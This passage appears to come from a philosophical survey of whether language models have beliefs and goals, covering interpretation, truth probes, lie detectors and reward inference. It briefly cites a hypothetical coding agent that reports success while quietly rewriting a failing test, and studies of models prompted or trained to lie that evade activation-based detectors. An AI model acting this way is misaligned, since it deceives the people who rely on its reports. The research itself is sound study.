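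The trade-off between beliefs and desires also arises here. If a chatbot agrees with a user's wrong answer to a sum, it may believe the answer and want to be accurate, or it may disbelieve it and want to please. Asking for the same sum in a new conversation seems to settle which explanation is right, but only if the belief stays the same between conversations.

Interpretationism faces a well-known objection. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up each reply in an enormous stored table. We could predict the machine's replies by attributing beliefs to it just as well as we can predict a person's, so anyone who considers only behaviour must say that the machine has beliefs. Many philosophers find this unacceptable and hold that having beliefs also requires the right kind of internal state.

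### New names for new things

People who deny that models have beliefs need another explanation of why the models' outputs seem meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald develop one for the view that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier. Like Koch, they hold that a model's words can inherit meaning from the training text, and they extend this to new sentences. A program that swaps names at random might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564", a false sentence that nobody had written before. The new sentence would still be meaningful, because its name comes from texts about Plato and its structure from the original sentence, which was meaningful.

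Invented names don't fit this account. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and give facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although no one used it for him in the training text. They think a model could also draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, then name and describe its parts, so that the things named would be new as well.

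According to the standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something with it. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether people could supply the intention, and give a counterexample to each suggestion:

- **Raters.** Models that never received human feedback could probably do the task too.
- **Designers.** One team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another might build the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model could name things.
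- **Users.** A random text generator could produce the prompt by chance.
- **Readers.** A frog might evolve a croak that sounds like "rain" and make it only on nights before a rainy day. People could learn about the next day's weather from it, but the croak still wouldn't be the English word.

They consider the appeal to readers the most promising, but conclude that the problem disappears if the model itself has intentions. This gives some support to the view that the model has them. One can still reply that "Marion Starlight" doesn't refer to anyone, and they have some sympathy for that reply.

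The argument does less to show which intention the model has. They note that it might intend to refer to Robespierre, or to whoever the name "Robespierre" refers to, among other possibilities. The description also mostly fits Saint-Just, who served on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day, so it isn't clear that the model meant one man rather than the other.

### Full attitudes and alien contents

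In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend a stronger conclusion without relying on interpretationism. They begin with what they take to be a simple observation, that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers correctly. They then argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows something also believes it. They add that answering is an action, and that actions involve intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and plans. They treat these links as reasonable defaults that strong contrary evidence could overturn.

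Sceptics will reject the opening observation because it assumes that ChatGPT understands something, which is the point in dispute. Cappelen and Dever reply that hundreds of millions of users make the same observation and that it is more certain than any philosophical theory of understanding. But users would say much the same about a model that represented only text about Paris, not Paris itself, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the model's states mean.

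The philosopher Emma Borg objects that model outputs aim at plausibility rather than truth, so they aren't assertions. Cappelen and Dever answer that people also make things up and reason badly but still aim at truth. They respond to the objection that desire requires pleasure by saying that one of them wants to run another 50-kilometre race but would take no pleasure in having done it.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, more cautiously treat people's readiness to talk about a chatbot's beliefs as evidence that it has them, though later findings could defeat that evidence. They argue that the model's predicting the next token doesn't defeat it, just as a description of a person's neurons doesn't rule out that the person has beliefs. Any output is compatible with "it predicts tokens", so we also can't infer from this description which tasks a model will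 fail. They accept beliefs and desires only in an undemanding sense, such as Fodor's, on which a belief is an internal state with a content and the right effects. This leaves open what gives the state its content.

In a more speculative chapter, Cappelen and Dever ask whether an AI system could have contents that no human language expresses. They imagine a system that searches for the cause of falling life expectancy in a community and identifies a factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. We may have no words for what these have in common. A possible real case is a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an early model. GPT-4 tentatively associated the neuron with truth, skin or sun. It might represent an odd disjunction or one thing that people have no concept of. Cappelen and Dever accept that a pattern of activity doesn't by itself show that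 the neuron represents anything.

Alien content could still be determinate. The system might represent exactly one factor, even if every English description of it were slightly wrong. But this would be hard to distinguish from indeterminacy, because in both cases several translations would fit about equally well.

Davidson doubted that we could recognise something as a language and yet be unable to translate it. Cappelen and Dever reply that we might see that a system was sorting things intelligently even if none of our categories matched its own. They suggest communicating through the nearest human contents, even though this may leave something out, as describing a painting in words can. They also say that we might be unable to begin applying Davidson's method, because familiar AI systems may have nothing like desires. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier argument that ChatGPT has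 desires.

### Why animals are easier to interpret

Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's approach, and much of their paper is about how hard it is to apply to models. They compare models with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, a learned habit is the better explanation. This test works because there is little doubt about what the dog wants.

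There is no such agreement about what models want. Smith and colleagues compare the claim that every model wants to reduce its training error to the claim that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. The claim about animals describes the process that shaped them, and an animal may never think about fitness.

It is also hard to change one of a model's beliefs without changing anything else. The obvious method is to change the prompt, but the model may take a new description of its situation as an instruction to play a part. A text-only chatbot does nothing except produce text, so we can't check its statements against its other actions. When a man says a bridge is safe but refuses to cross it, his refusal shows what he believes. But if a chatbot says the bridge is safe and later says it isn't, it's not obvious which statement, if either, expresses its real belief.

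Smith and colleagues describe an example in which a user asks Google's Gemma 3 a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help him build a biological weapon, and tells the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gives a wrong letter and then explains that it is trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model seriously trying to deceive him would be unlikely to reveal this. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma "wanted" both to refuse and to follow the instruction to give a letter. They also consider the possibility that it wanted to deceive him but couldn't suppress its usual disclaimer.

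### The model, the conversation or the character

So far "the model" has meant a single believer, but an interpreter could attribute beliefs and goals to the weights, which are the same in every conversation, to one conversation, or to the character that the model plays in it. Smith and colleagues report two cases in which this choice matters.

In one, a prompt tells the model that it is a secret agent guarding classified documents under the White House and that only it knows about a security breach there. The President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and racing adrenaline. When the researchers followed prompts of this kind by telling the model it could stop role-playing and asking it to describe itself, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again.

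In the other case, Smith and colleagues told Gemini in the prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. The same request to stop role-playing usually had no effect, although convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen sometimes did. They think the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. They reject the explanation that Gemini was only following instructions, because the prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect.

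This comparison doesn't quite settle whether Gemini believed it was Qwen, because a model told to pretend can obey a later request to stop, whereas a model told that it *is* Qwen has no pretence to drop. Gemini may have believed the prompt and answered honestly, or it may have followed the prompt without believing it. As with Karl's umbrella, either combination of belief and desire would explain the behaviour.

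| What we interpret | Prompt about Qwen | Prompt about the secret agent |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, across all conversations | Usually disposed to identify as Gemini | No lasting belief about a breach |
| This conversation | May believe that it is Qwen | Probably treats the scene as fiction |
| The character | Believes that it is Qwen | Believes there was a breach and lies about it |

Whether Gemini lied to the President depends on who we take the speaker to be. The character lied, but the conversation as a whole may only be a story in which a character lies.

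Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that we treat a chatbot as playing a character. We can then say what the character believes without attributing the belief to the model underneath. They also suggested that a model often keeps many characters open at once and narrows them down as the conversation continues. Their example is the game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user regenerates the final reply several times, the chatbot may reveal a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers, which would mean it had never settled on one.

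The same test would show whether "Marion Starlight" was Robespierre all along. One could rerun the conversation many times from the end of GPT-4's description, asking each time who the person was. If some answers were Robespierre and others Saint-Just, that would suggest that the text had never determined which of them it described. A newer model that writes private notes before it answers could first write a name in those notes, and the name would then stay the same for the rest of the conversation.

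Later work suggests that one character is more permanent than the rest. Fine-tuning gives most chatbots a default character, a helpful and honest assistant that appears unless a prompt replaces it. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions in the activations of two open models that corresponded to traits such as flattery. Adding one of these directions to the activations strengthened the trait, and fine-tuning that changed a model's character also moved its activations along these directions. So a character can depend on lasting features of the weights as well as on the prompt.

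Which beliefs are stable depends on whether we take the believer to be the weights, the default character or a single conversation. If we interpret the weights, the stable beliefs are those that persist under nearly any prompt, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The default character also has beliefs about itself, such as which company made it, which last until a prompt assigns the model a different character. A single conversation can also have beliefs that exist nowhere else, such as that Lu is a professor of French history.

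Lewis's own theory doesn't settle the choice. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis said he had stated the problem too individualistically, and that asking about Karl alone would be right only if Karl were unique. What a state does in others of Karl's kind matters too. But it is unclear what a conversation's kind would be. It could be conversations with the same weights, versions of Gemini, or chatbots in general.

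### Whether people are any different

Much of this indeterminacy also affects people. Quine's argument applies to any speaker, and the umbrella calculation was about a man. People also make errors that are hard to reconcile with any one set of beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues mention that many people, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, answer "two" even though they know the ark was Noah's. It is hard to say whether they briefly believed that Moses built the ark.

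Interpretation is more constrained for people, though. Everyone needs food and sleep, which limits the desires an interpreter can assign, and people act on their beliefs for years in a world where mistakes have consequences. Models that work as agents are closer to this than chatbots are. If a coding agent reports that a program works and then quietly rewrites the test that the program failed, the rewriting counts against its report. In respects like these, models and people seem to differ in degree.

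A bigger difference is the choice of what to treat as the believer. An actor who plays Hamlet shows by his behaviour outside the theatre that he doesn't believe his father was murdered. When a model stops playing one character, it usually starts playing another, even if that is only the default assistant. Lewis's perfect solution is therefore least likely for the model as a whole, because no single set of beliefs fits all its conversations well. A single conversation or a well-trained character could still have fairly determinate beliefs if its behaviour is consistent enough for one interpretation to be better than the others.

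## Evidence about beliefs inside language models

Economists can encourage people to report their confidence honestly by paying them according to the accuracy of their forecasts. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability x that it will rain, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it stays dry. If she thinks rain is 70 per cent likely, she expects 79 cents for announcing 0.7 and only 75 cents for announcing 0.9. This method doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) therefore proposes looking inside the model for a representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and helps determine the model's output.

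### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for treating such a representation as a belief. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Example of what it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tags are mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs | A state that follows the length of a sentence |
| Coherence | The tags fit together when sentences are reworded, negated or combined | A state that tags both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true |
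| Uniformity | One way of reading the tags works on every subject | A direction that stands for truth in sentences about cities and for falsehood in sentences about animals |
| Use | The model relies on the tags to produce its output | Information that a probe can read but the model ignores |

Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since a model trained on falsehoods might reasonably believe them, but reasonableness is much harder to test than truth. They also limit the standard to settled questions that the model has had a chance to learn about, which excludes claims like "Humans have free will".

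To test whether a model uses its internal tags for true and false, a researcher might alter the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" so that the statement is tagged "false". The researcher then asks the model which of two similar record players, priced at $50 and $75, a thrifty buyer should choose. If the model now recommends the $75 one, it was relying on the tag. Most cases are harder to check, because true beliefs are as useful to a model that aims to deceive as to one that aims to inform.

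A state that met all four standards would be a good candidate for the attitude of belief, since tagging a sentence as true and relying on the tag is much of what believing it involves. The standards do less to fix the state's content. In these experiments, the researcher takes the content from the sentence she enters, so if the model tags "Dogs bark" as true, she reports a belief that dogs bark. Accuracy supports this reading over some others. For example, if we took the model to mean *left* by "right", it would be wrong about where most things are. But *dogs bark* and *reliable texts describe dogs as barking* are both true, and they would lead the model to give the same answers. The standards can rule out a content that is false when the model tags the sentence as true, but they can't distinguish between contents that are true in all the same cases.

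### The first truth probes

The early experiments used models that are small and old by 2026 standards, but they introduced methods and problems that are still current. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They built most of them from tables. For example, they used the row for hydrogen to write "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", then made the sentence false by substituting a number from another row. They ran the sentences through a model and trained a small neural network to predict from the model's activations which sentences were true. They always tested this probe on a subject left out of its training.

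Probes on the best layer of OPT-6.7b, a Facebook model with 6.7 billion weights, averaged 71 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Asking the model directly gave only 54 per cent, even with five labelled examples in the prompt. On a second model, LLaMA 2, the probes averaged 83 per cent.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), the philosophers who later set the four standards, repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30b. They also tested the probes on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover the three layers they studied.

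| Test sentences | Probes trained on affirmative sentences | Probes also trained on negations about the other subject |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 81–83% | – |
| Negated facts | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | – |
| Negated companies | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would be wrong about a negation whenever it was right about the original sentence, so it would score about 18 per cent on the negated facts. The actual probes scored higher than that, but worse than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences. The way Azaria and Mitchell made their false sentences suggests that this feature might be how familiar a pairing is. Writers often mention hydrogen together with the atomic number 1 and seldom with 34, so a probe could do well by detecting familiar pairings,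 which adding "not" leaves unchanged.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method from Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It trains probes for coherence instead of accuracy, by having them give a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. This method proved fragile too. Many properties other than truth are coherent in this way, such as *true in an imaginary world where Napoleon won at Waterloo*.

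### Directions for truth

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that large enough models represent the truth of simple sentences along a direction in their activations. They computed this direction by subtracting the average activation for false sentences from the average for true ones. When they asked a model whether a statement was true, shifting its activations along this direction could change how it treated the statement. These results are evidence that the representation is accurate and that the models use it. But the direction for affirmative sentences about cities sometimes differed from the direction for negated ones, which Herrmann and Levinstein consider weak evidence that models don't represent truth uniformly.

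Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found two directions, one that follows truth in general and one that also depends on whether the sentence is negated. In an idealised version, each sentence has a value of 1 or −1 along each direction.

| Sentence | General direction | Direction sensitive to negation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
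| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |

The right-hand column shows whether the sentence would be true without the word "not". The two columns agree on affirmative sentences, so training a probe only on those does not favor either column. Suppose the probe adds the general reading to twice the other reading. It gets 3 for "Paris is in France" and −3 for "Paris is in Spain", both correct. For "Paris is not in Spain" it gets 1 − 2 = −1, and for "Paris is not in France" it gets −1 + 2 = 1, both wrong. This would explain how a probe could score below chance on negations. Earlier researchers had found that a probe trained on affirmative and negated sentences about one topic could work on other topics and on new kinds of sentence. Bürger and his colleagues argue that the general direction is the one that carries over.

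### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work has extended these findings but also raised doubts about them. A 2025 study by Bao and colleagues tested truth directions on logical transformations of sentences and on question answering. Friedman and Duede cite it as a sign that researchers can overcome many of the earlier problems. However, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested several kinds of probe on rewritten sentences, some of them less familiar to the model than the originals, and found that the representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to familiar text. Where the rewriting preserves a sentence's meaning, this dependence is a failure of coherence.

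Most of these probes are also limited to calling every sentence either true or false. Someone who has never heard of Tiztoutine, a Moroccan town that Azaria and Mitchell use as an example, neither believes nor disbelieves that 30,000 people live there. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identifies three flawed assumptions in earlier methods and proposes a probe with more than two possible answers. It combines this probe with a statistical procedure that accounts for how uncertain each answer is.

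Asking models directly has also become more effective. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that asking a model whether its own statements were truthful scored 0.82, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their best method, which put the question to a model fine-tuned for honesty, scored only 0.88. OPT-6.7b had done barely better than chance when asked, so probes may have outperformed direct questions in 2023 partly because the models were weak.

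Testing any of these methods requires a model that believes the opposite of what it says. *Did you lie*, a comparison of lie detectors, found that most models trained for this purpose don't clearly meet that condition. The researchers trained 13 new ones and used the models' written reasoning as evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse when the model had been trained to lie.

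The training may have changed how the model represents the belief, so that the detectors no longer read it correctly, or it may have changed the belief itself. The written reasoning supports the first explanation, but this evidence is imperfect because models often give false accounts of why they said something.

Researchers still use Azaria and Mitchell's original probe. *LUMOS* (2026) applies it to multiple-choice questions to measure what a model knows. The probe scores each of the four answers, and the highest-scoring one counts as the model's choice. Comparing answers to the same question avoids some differences in wording, but if the most popular answer is also correct, the comparison can't show whether the probe responds to truth or popularity.

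### True, widely believed or accepted by experts

Test sentences have to be settled statements of fact, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many other properties are correlated with truth in such sentences. For example, scientists accept the true ones, and most people can easily check them online. This is the disjunction problem again, since the sentences that activate a truth direction may be both true and widely believed.

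High accuracy does little to show that a probe tracks truth rather than something correlated with it, such as popular belief. Suppose truth and popular belief agree on 980 of 1,000 test sentences. A probe that follows popular belief perfectly will score 98 per cent on truth, and only the other 20 sentences can distinguish it from a probe that tracks truth. The sentences below show how the properties a probe might track can differ.

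| Sentence | True | Widely believed | Accepted by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | No | Yes | No |
| In botany, a banana is a berry | Yes | No | Yes |
| 48,317 × 263 = 12,707,371 | Yes | No | Not yet, as probably no expert has considered it |
| The continents move (for a model trained only on text from before 1930) | Yes | No | Mostly not |

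The sentences about the Great Wall and bananas separate truth from popular belief but not from expert opinion. The multiplication separates truth from what experts have said, but a probe that tracks *what experts would conclude if they checked* would also classify it as true.

The sentence about continents avoids this by using a question on which most experts of the time were wrong. Researchers can't write a similar sentence about today's experts, because they depend on those experts to label the sentences. A wrong answer from the old model would also be hard to interpret, because a "false" tag on "The continents move" could stand for expert opinion, or it could stand for truth and be mistaken.

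A decisive test would therefore need evidence that the model can work out the right answer, so that ignorance can't explain a mistake. It would also need many sentences on which the candidates disagree, some true but rarely believed and others false but widely believed.

Determining whether a probe's direction concerns truth or popular belief would require an intervention. A current model can usually answer both "Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon?" and "Do most people think it is?", so it may well represent both truth and popular belief. Researchers could change its activations along the probe's direction and ask both questions. The direction probably concerns truth if only the first answer changes, and popular belief if only the second does.

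Coherence can also help show whether a tag tracks common belief. Most people have no opinion about the population of Tiztoutine, so neither "30,000 people live there" nor its negation is widely believed, although one of them is true. A tag that marks exactly one sentence in every such pair as true therefore isn't tracking common belief.

### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers wants to explain a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, which requires recovering much more than a label for truth. He calls this propositional interpretability. Its central challenge is thought logging, which means building a program that takes the computational facts about a model and lists the model's attitudes as they occur. His sample log comes from a game of chess. The invented example below concerns a user whose dog has eaten chocolate, and gives two logs that might fit the same computation.

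| Attitude | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement, probability 0.95 | The user's dog has eaten chocolate | The user says that her dog has eaten chocolate |
| Judgement, probability 0.99 | Chocolate is poisonous to dogs | Reliable texts say that chocolate is poisonous to dogs |
| Goal | The dog gets treatment | The answer recommends treatment |
| Action | Tell the user to phone a vet | Tell the user to phone a vet |

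No log could list every belief, because someone who believes that dogs bark arguably also believes that dogs bark or the moon is made of cheese, and any other claim could take the place of the one about the moon. Chalmers suggests restricting the log to active judgements or to the most important attitudes.

Existing methods provide only parts of a log of a model's beliefs. With an ordinary probe, someone must choose the proposition in advance. Jiahai Feng and colleagues got further in 2024 by combining probes that read names, countries and which name goes with which country. Together, these probes can extract propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only of the kinds the researchers have prepared for.

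In another experiment, Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but when given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". It is unclear whether a log for this model should include the belief that the tower is in Rome.

The logging program also needs a theory of content to determine which contents to log. According to Chalmers, most such theories appeal to information (what a state correlates with) or use (what the state goes on to do). Probes test for information, while interventions test for use. He notes that information works well for perception but less well for concepts such as democracy, and that a state's use is often compatible with several contents, so philosophers increasingly combine the two.

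Further experiments could partly distinguish log A from log B. If the user admits that she made up the dog, the first judgement in log A should disappear, while the first judgement in log B could remain, since she did say it. The second judgements are harder to distinguish, because the model learned about chocolate from texts and has no other source to check them against.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) argues that there may be no unique log of a model's attitudes. If a system has whatever attitudes best explain its behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets of attitudes may explain them equally well. The log would then depend on the interpreter's choices as well as on the model. The paper concludes that researchers must either give up this view of attitudes or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

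The model's environment and history could add constraints, if the right theory of content uses them. Chalmers also accepts that some beliefs may be indefinite. He suggests that a model whose answer changes with the prompt may lack a stable belief but have beliefs relative to a context.

### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can identify even which attitude a model has toward a claim. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it, or treating it as good enough to act on. For example, a hiker who thinks a mushroom is probably safe may still accept that it is poisonous when deciding whether to eat it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, but what a person accepts also depends on what is at stake.

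A claim that a model accepts without believing can still affect its output, fit with other claims and concern any subject. Many internal states would therefore meet the criteria for both belief and acceptance. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse to tell the two apart.

Beliefs that vary with context raise a similar problem. Some philosophers hold that a person's beliefs are divided into fragments, and that different situations call up different ones. A man might give his old PIN when asked for it but type the new one at a cash machine. To find out what he believes, one has to observe him in both situations. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards require uniformity across subject areas but don't specify how stable a belief must be over time or within a conversation.

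Friedman and Duede propose studying how models behave in varied settings instead. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody could discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. Researchers would vary a model's training, its standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They would also look for severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis being tested were false.

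Two of their examples are studies that did not need a truth direction. In the first, from 2025, Geng and colleagues asked models questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. Both the answers and the choices shifted significantly after the models debated the issue or read about it. In the second, Sui and colleagues found that made-up answers tend to read more like stories, so a story-like answer deserves extra checking.

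These results help predict what a model will do, but they don't establish what it believes. Friedman and Duede themselves say that one can state Geng and colleagues' result without assuming that models have beliefs. Different combinations of beliefs and desires can also explain the same behaviour, which is why Smith and colleagues' cases were so hard to interpret.

A defender of internal evidence could reply that researchers can also use probes in varied contexts. Suppose they have a direction that passes the earlier tests for truth. They could then describe a mushroom to a model, read the tag for "This mushroom is safe to eat", and change the evidence and the stakes separately.

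| Change to the prompt | If the tag marks belief | If the tag marks acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Better evidence that the mushroom is safe, same stakes | Moves towards "true" | Moves towards "true" |
| Same evidence, but the user now plans to eat it instead of photographing it | Stays the same | Moves towards "false" |

The model's advice wouldn't reveal this difference, because the model should warn the user against eating the mushroom in either case. A researcher relying on behaviour could ask the model how likely the mushroom is to be safe, but would then have to trust the answer. The internal experiment also relies on behaviour, because researchers must first check that the direction still works when the context changes. It may not, since *Did you lie* found that activation-based detectors that worked when models were prompted to lie did much worse when models were trained to lie.

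## Goals and the many descriptions that fit them

A researcher can check a model's beliefs against the facts, but not its goals. If a chatbot has the goal that a sick dog gets treatment, the goal isn't mistaken just because nobody has treated the dog or ever will.

### How a state can be about something that doesn't exist yet

Theories that derive content from causes have particular trouble with goals, because a goal can be about a future event, which can't have caused it. One answer is that a goal represents what it tends to cause. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, a desire to eat ice cream represents ice cream because it tends to make a person eat some. But the desire also tends to make the person queue, pay and get sticky fingers, and a theory has to explain why it isn't a desire for those. This is the distality problem again, applied to a state's effects instead of its causes. The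 answer also fails for desires that never have their intended effect, such as a wish to meet a unicorn.

Fodor's account treats content and attitude separately, so it doesn't require any causal link between a desire and its fulfilment. If Ana's symbol "dog" means *dog* because of how dogs affect it, she can use the same symbol to think about a dog she hopes to own. She combines it with other symbols into a sentence of her inner code, and the sentence's causal role determines whether she believes or wants what it expresses. A desire, together with beliefs about how to satisfy it, tends to cause actions that would make the sentence true. Philosophers often picture this as keeping some sentences in a "belief box" and others in a "desire box".

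This account leaves much unsettled about a language model's goals. Any uncertainty about what the model's concepts mean carries over to its goals. If its dog feature means *text about dogs*, a goal that involves the feature may only be to produce an answer in which a dog gets treatment, whatever happens to any actual dog. A network's states also aren't labelled as beliefs or desires, so researchers have to work out which of them, if any, have the role of desires. And the role as described doesn't separate ends from means, since someone who wants coins only to buy bread will still work to get coins.

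### Predictions that make themselves true

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe compared a man's shopping list with the list of a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. But if a list doesn't match what is in the basket, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in what he wrote. Philosophers use the example to distinguish intentions from beliefs.

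A language model's probabilities for the next word resemble the detective's list in pretraining, because training adjusts them to match the text. When a chatbot answers a user, they are more like the shopper's list, because they help produce the text. A state that represents "this answer will recommend a vet" could therefore be a forecast of the answer, a plan for it, or both.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes a state of this kind. He argues that a model can infer the goals of a text's likely writer, and that its representation of these goals can influence the text it goes on to generate as a writer's own intentions would. Suppose a letter begins with a complaint about a broken kettle. The model may infer that the writer wants a refund and continue the letter with a request for one. The inferred goal starts out as something like a belief about another person,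 but it has some of the effects of an intention.

An experiment on rhyme suggests that models also have states directed at their own future output. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Features for the word "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line, and that line ended in "rabbit". The line ended in "habit" when they suppressed those features, and when they inserted features for "green" instead, the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

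In "Intention-like representations in language models?", Iwan Williams asks how far such states resemble intentions. According to the abstract, researchers have paid more attention to belief-like states. The AITEC Philosophy Podcast's interview about the paper highlights planning and directive function. A state has a directive function if its job is to bring something about, not just to describe it.

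The "rabbit" features do well on both counts, because they are active several words ahead and the model adapts the intervening words to suit them. One could still call them a forecast of how such a couplet ends, since changing a forecast would change the output too. But their content is clearer than that of most features, because the outcome is a word, which a text-only model can produce directly. The choice between *dog* and *text about dogs* therefore doesn't arise for a goal of this kind. These features don't show that the model has any goal that lasts beyond the end of the line.

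### Many rewards for one behaviour

To identify longer-lasting goals, observers usually start from behaviour. Computer scientists call a rule for choosing actions a policy and represent a goal as a reward function, R, which assigns a number to each step from one state, s, to the next, s′. An optimal policy receives the highest total reward, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1.

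Working backwards from a policy to a reward is harder than it looks. If every reward is zero, all policies earn the same total and are therefore all optimal, so the zero reward fits any behaviour whatever. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999) described a more interesting family of alternatives in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give each state any number you like, call it Φ, and define a new reward:

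R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that R and R′ always have the same optimal policies. For example, a robot can be on the floor or on its charger, and can stay or move at each step. It gets 1 point under R for every step that ends on the charger. Let γ be 0.5, and let Φ be 0 for the floor and 4 for the charger.

| Step | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Floor to floor | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
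| Floor to charger | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 3 |
| Charger to charger | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −1 |
| Charger to floor | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 4 = −4 |

Under R, the robot seems to want to be on the charger. Under R′, it seems to enjoy getting there and dislike staying, and to stay only because leaving is worse. Yet the best policy is the same under both. A robot that stays on the charger for good earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 under R and −2 under R′. If it leaves for one step and then returns for good, it earns 1 under R and −3 under R′. Both totals are 4 lower under R′, so staying is still better by the same margin. Every plan's total changes by this amount, because the formula adds each state's Φ on arrival and subtracts it on departure, which leaves only the Φ of the starting state.

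Davidson's comparison with Celsius and Fahrenheit suggests that R and R′ are the same goal in two notations, which seems right as long as γ is fixed. But suppose the robot becomes more patient, so that γ rises to 0.9 while the numbers in the table stay the same. Under R, it still stays on the charger. Under R′, it now loses 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points by staying for good and only 4 by leaving for good, so it leaves for good. The two rewards therefore lead to different behaviour when γ changes, a difference that the original behaviour didn't reveal.

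Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer can sometimes recover a reward, up to a constant, by watching agents that share it but have suitably different discount factors. Their result assumes that the agents choose with a known kind of randomness.

### Separating a goal from the way an agent pursues it

That assumption matters because real agents don't always choose well. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at it. In *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) model an agent as a reward R and a planner p that turns any reward into a policy π. The observer sees only the policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

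Many pairs give the same policy. For any planner p, define a reversed planner q that treats every reward as p would treat its negative, so that q(X) = p(−X) for any reward X. Then

q(−R) = p(R) = π

and reversing both signs leaves the behaviour exactly as it was. At least three explanations fit the robot that goes to its charger and stays there.

| Reward | Planner | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Gains a point for each step that ends on the charger | Picks the plan with the highest total | Goes to the charger and stays |
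| Loses a point for each step that ends on the charger | Picks the plan with the lowest total | Goes to the charger and stays |
| Always zero | Ignores the reward and always heads for the charger | Goes to the charger and stays |

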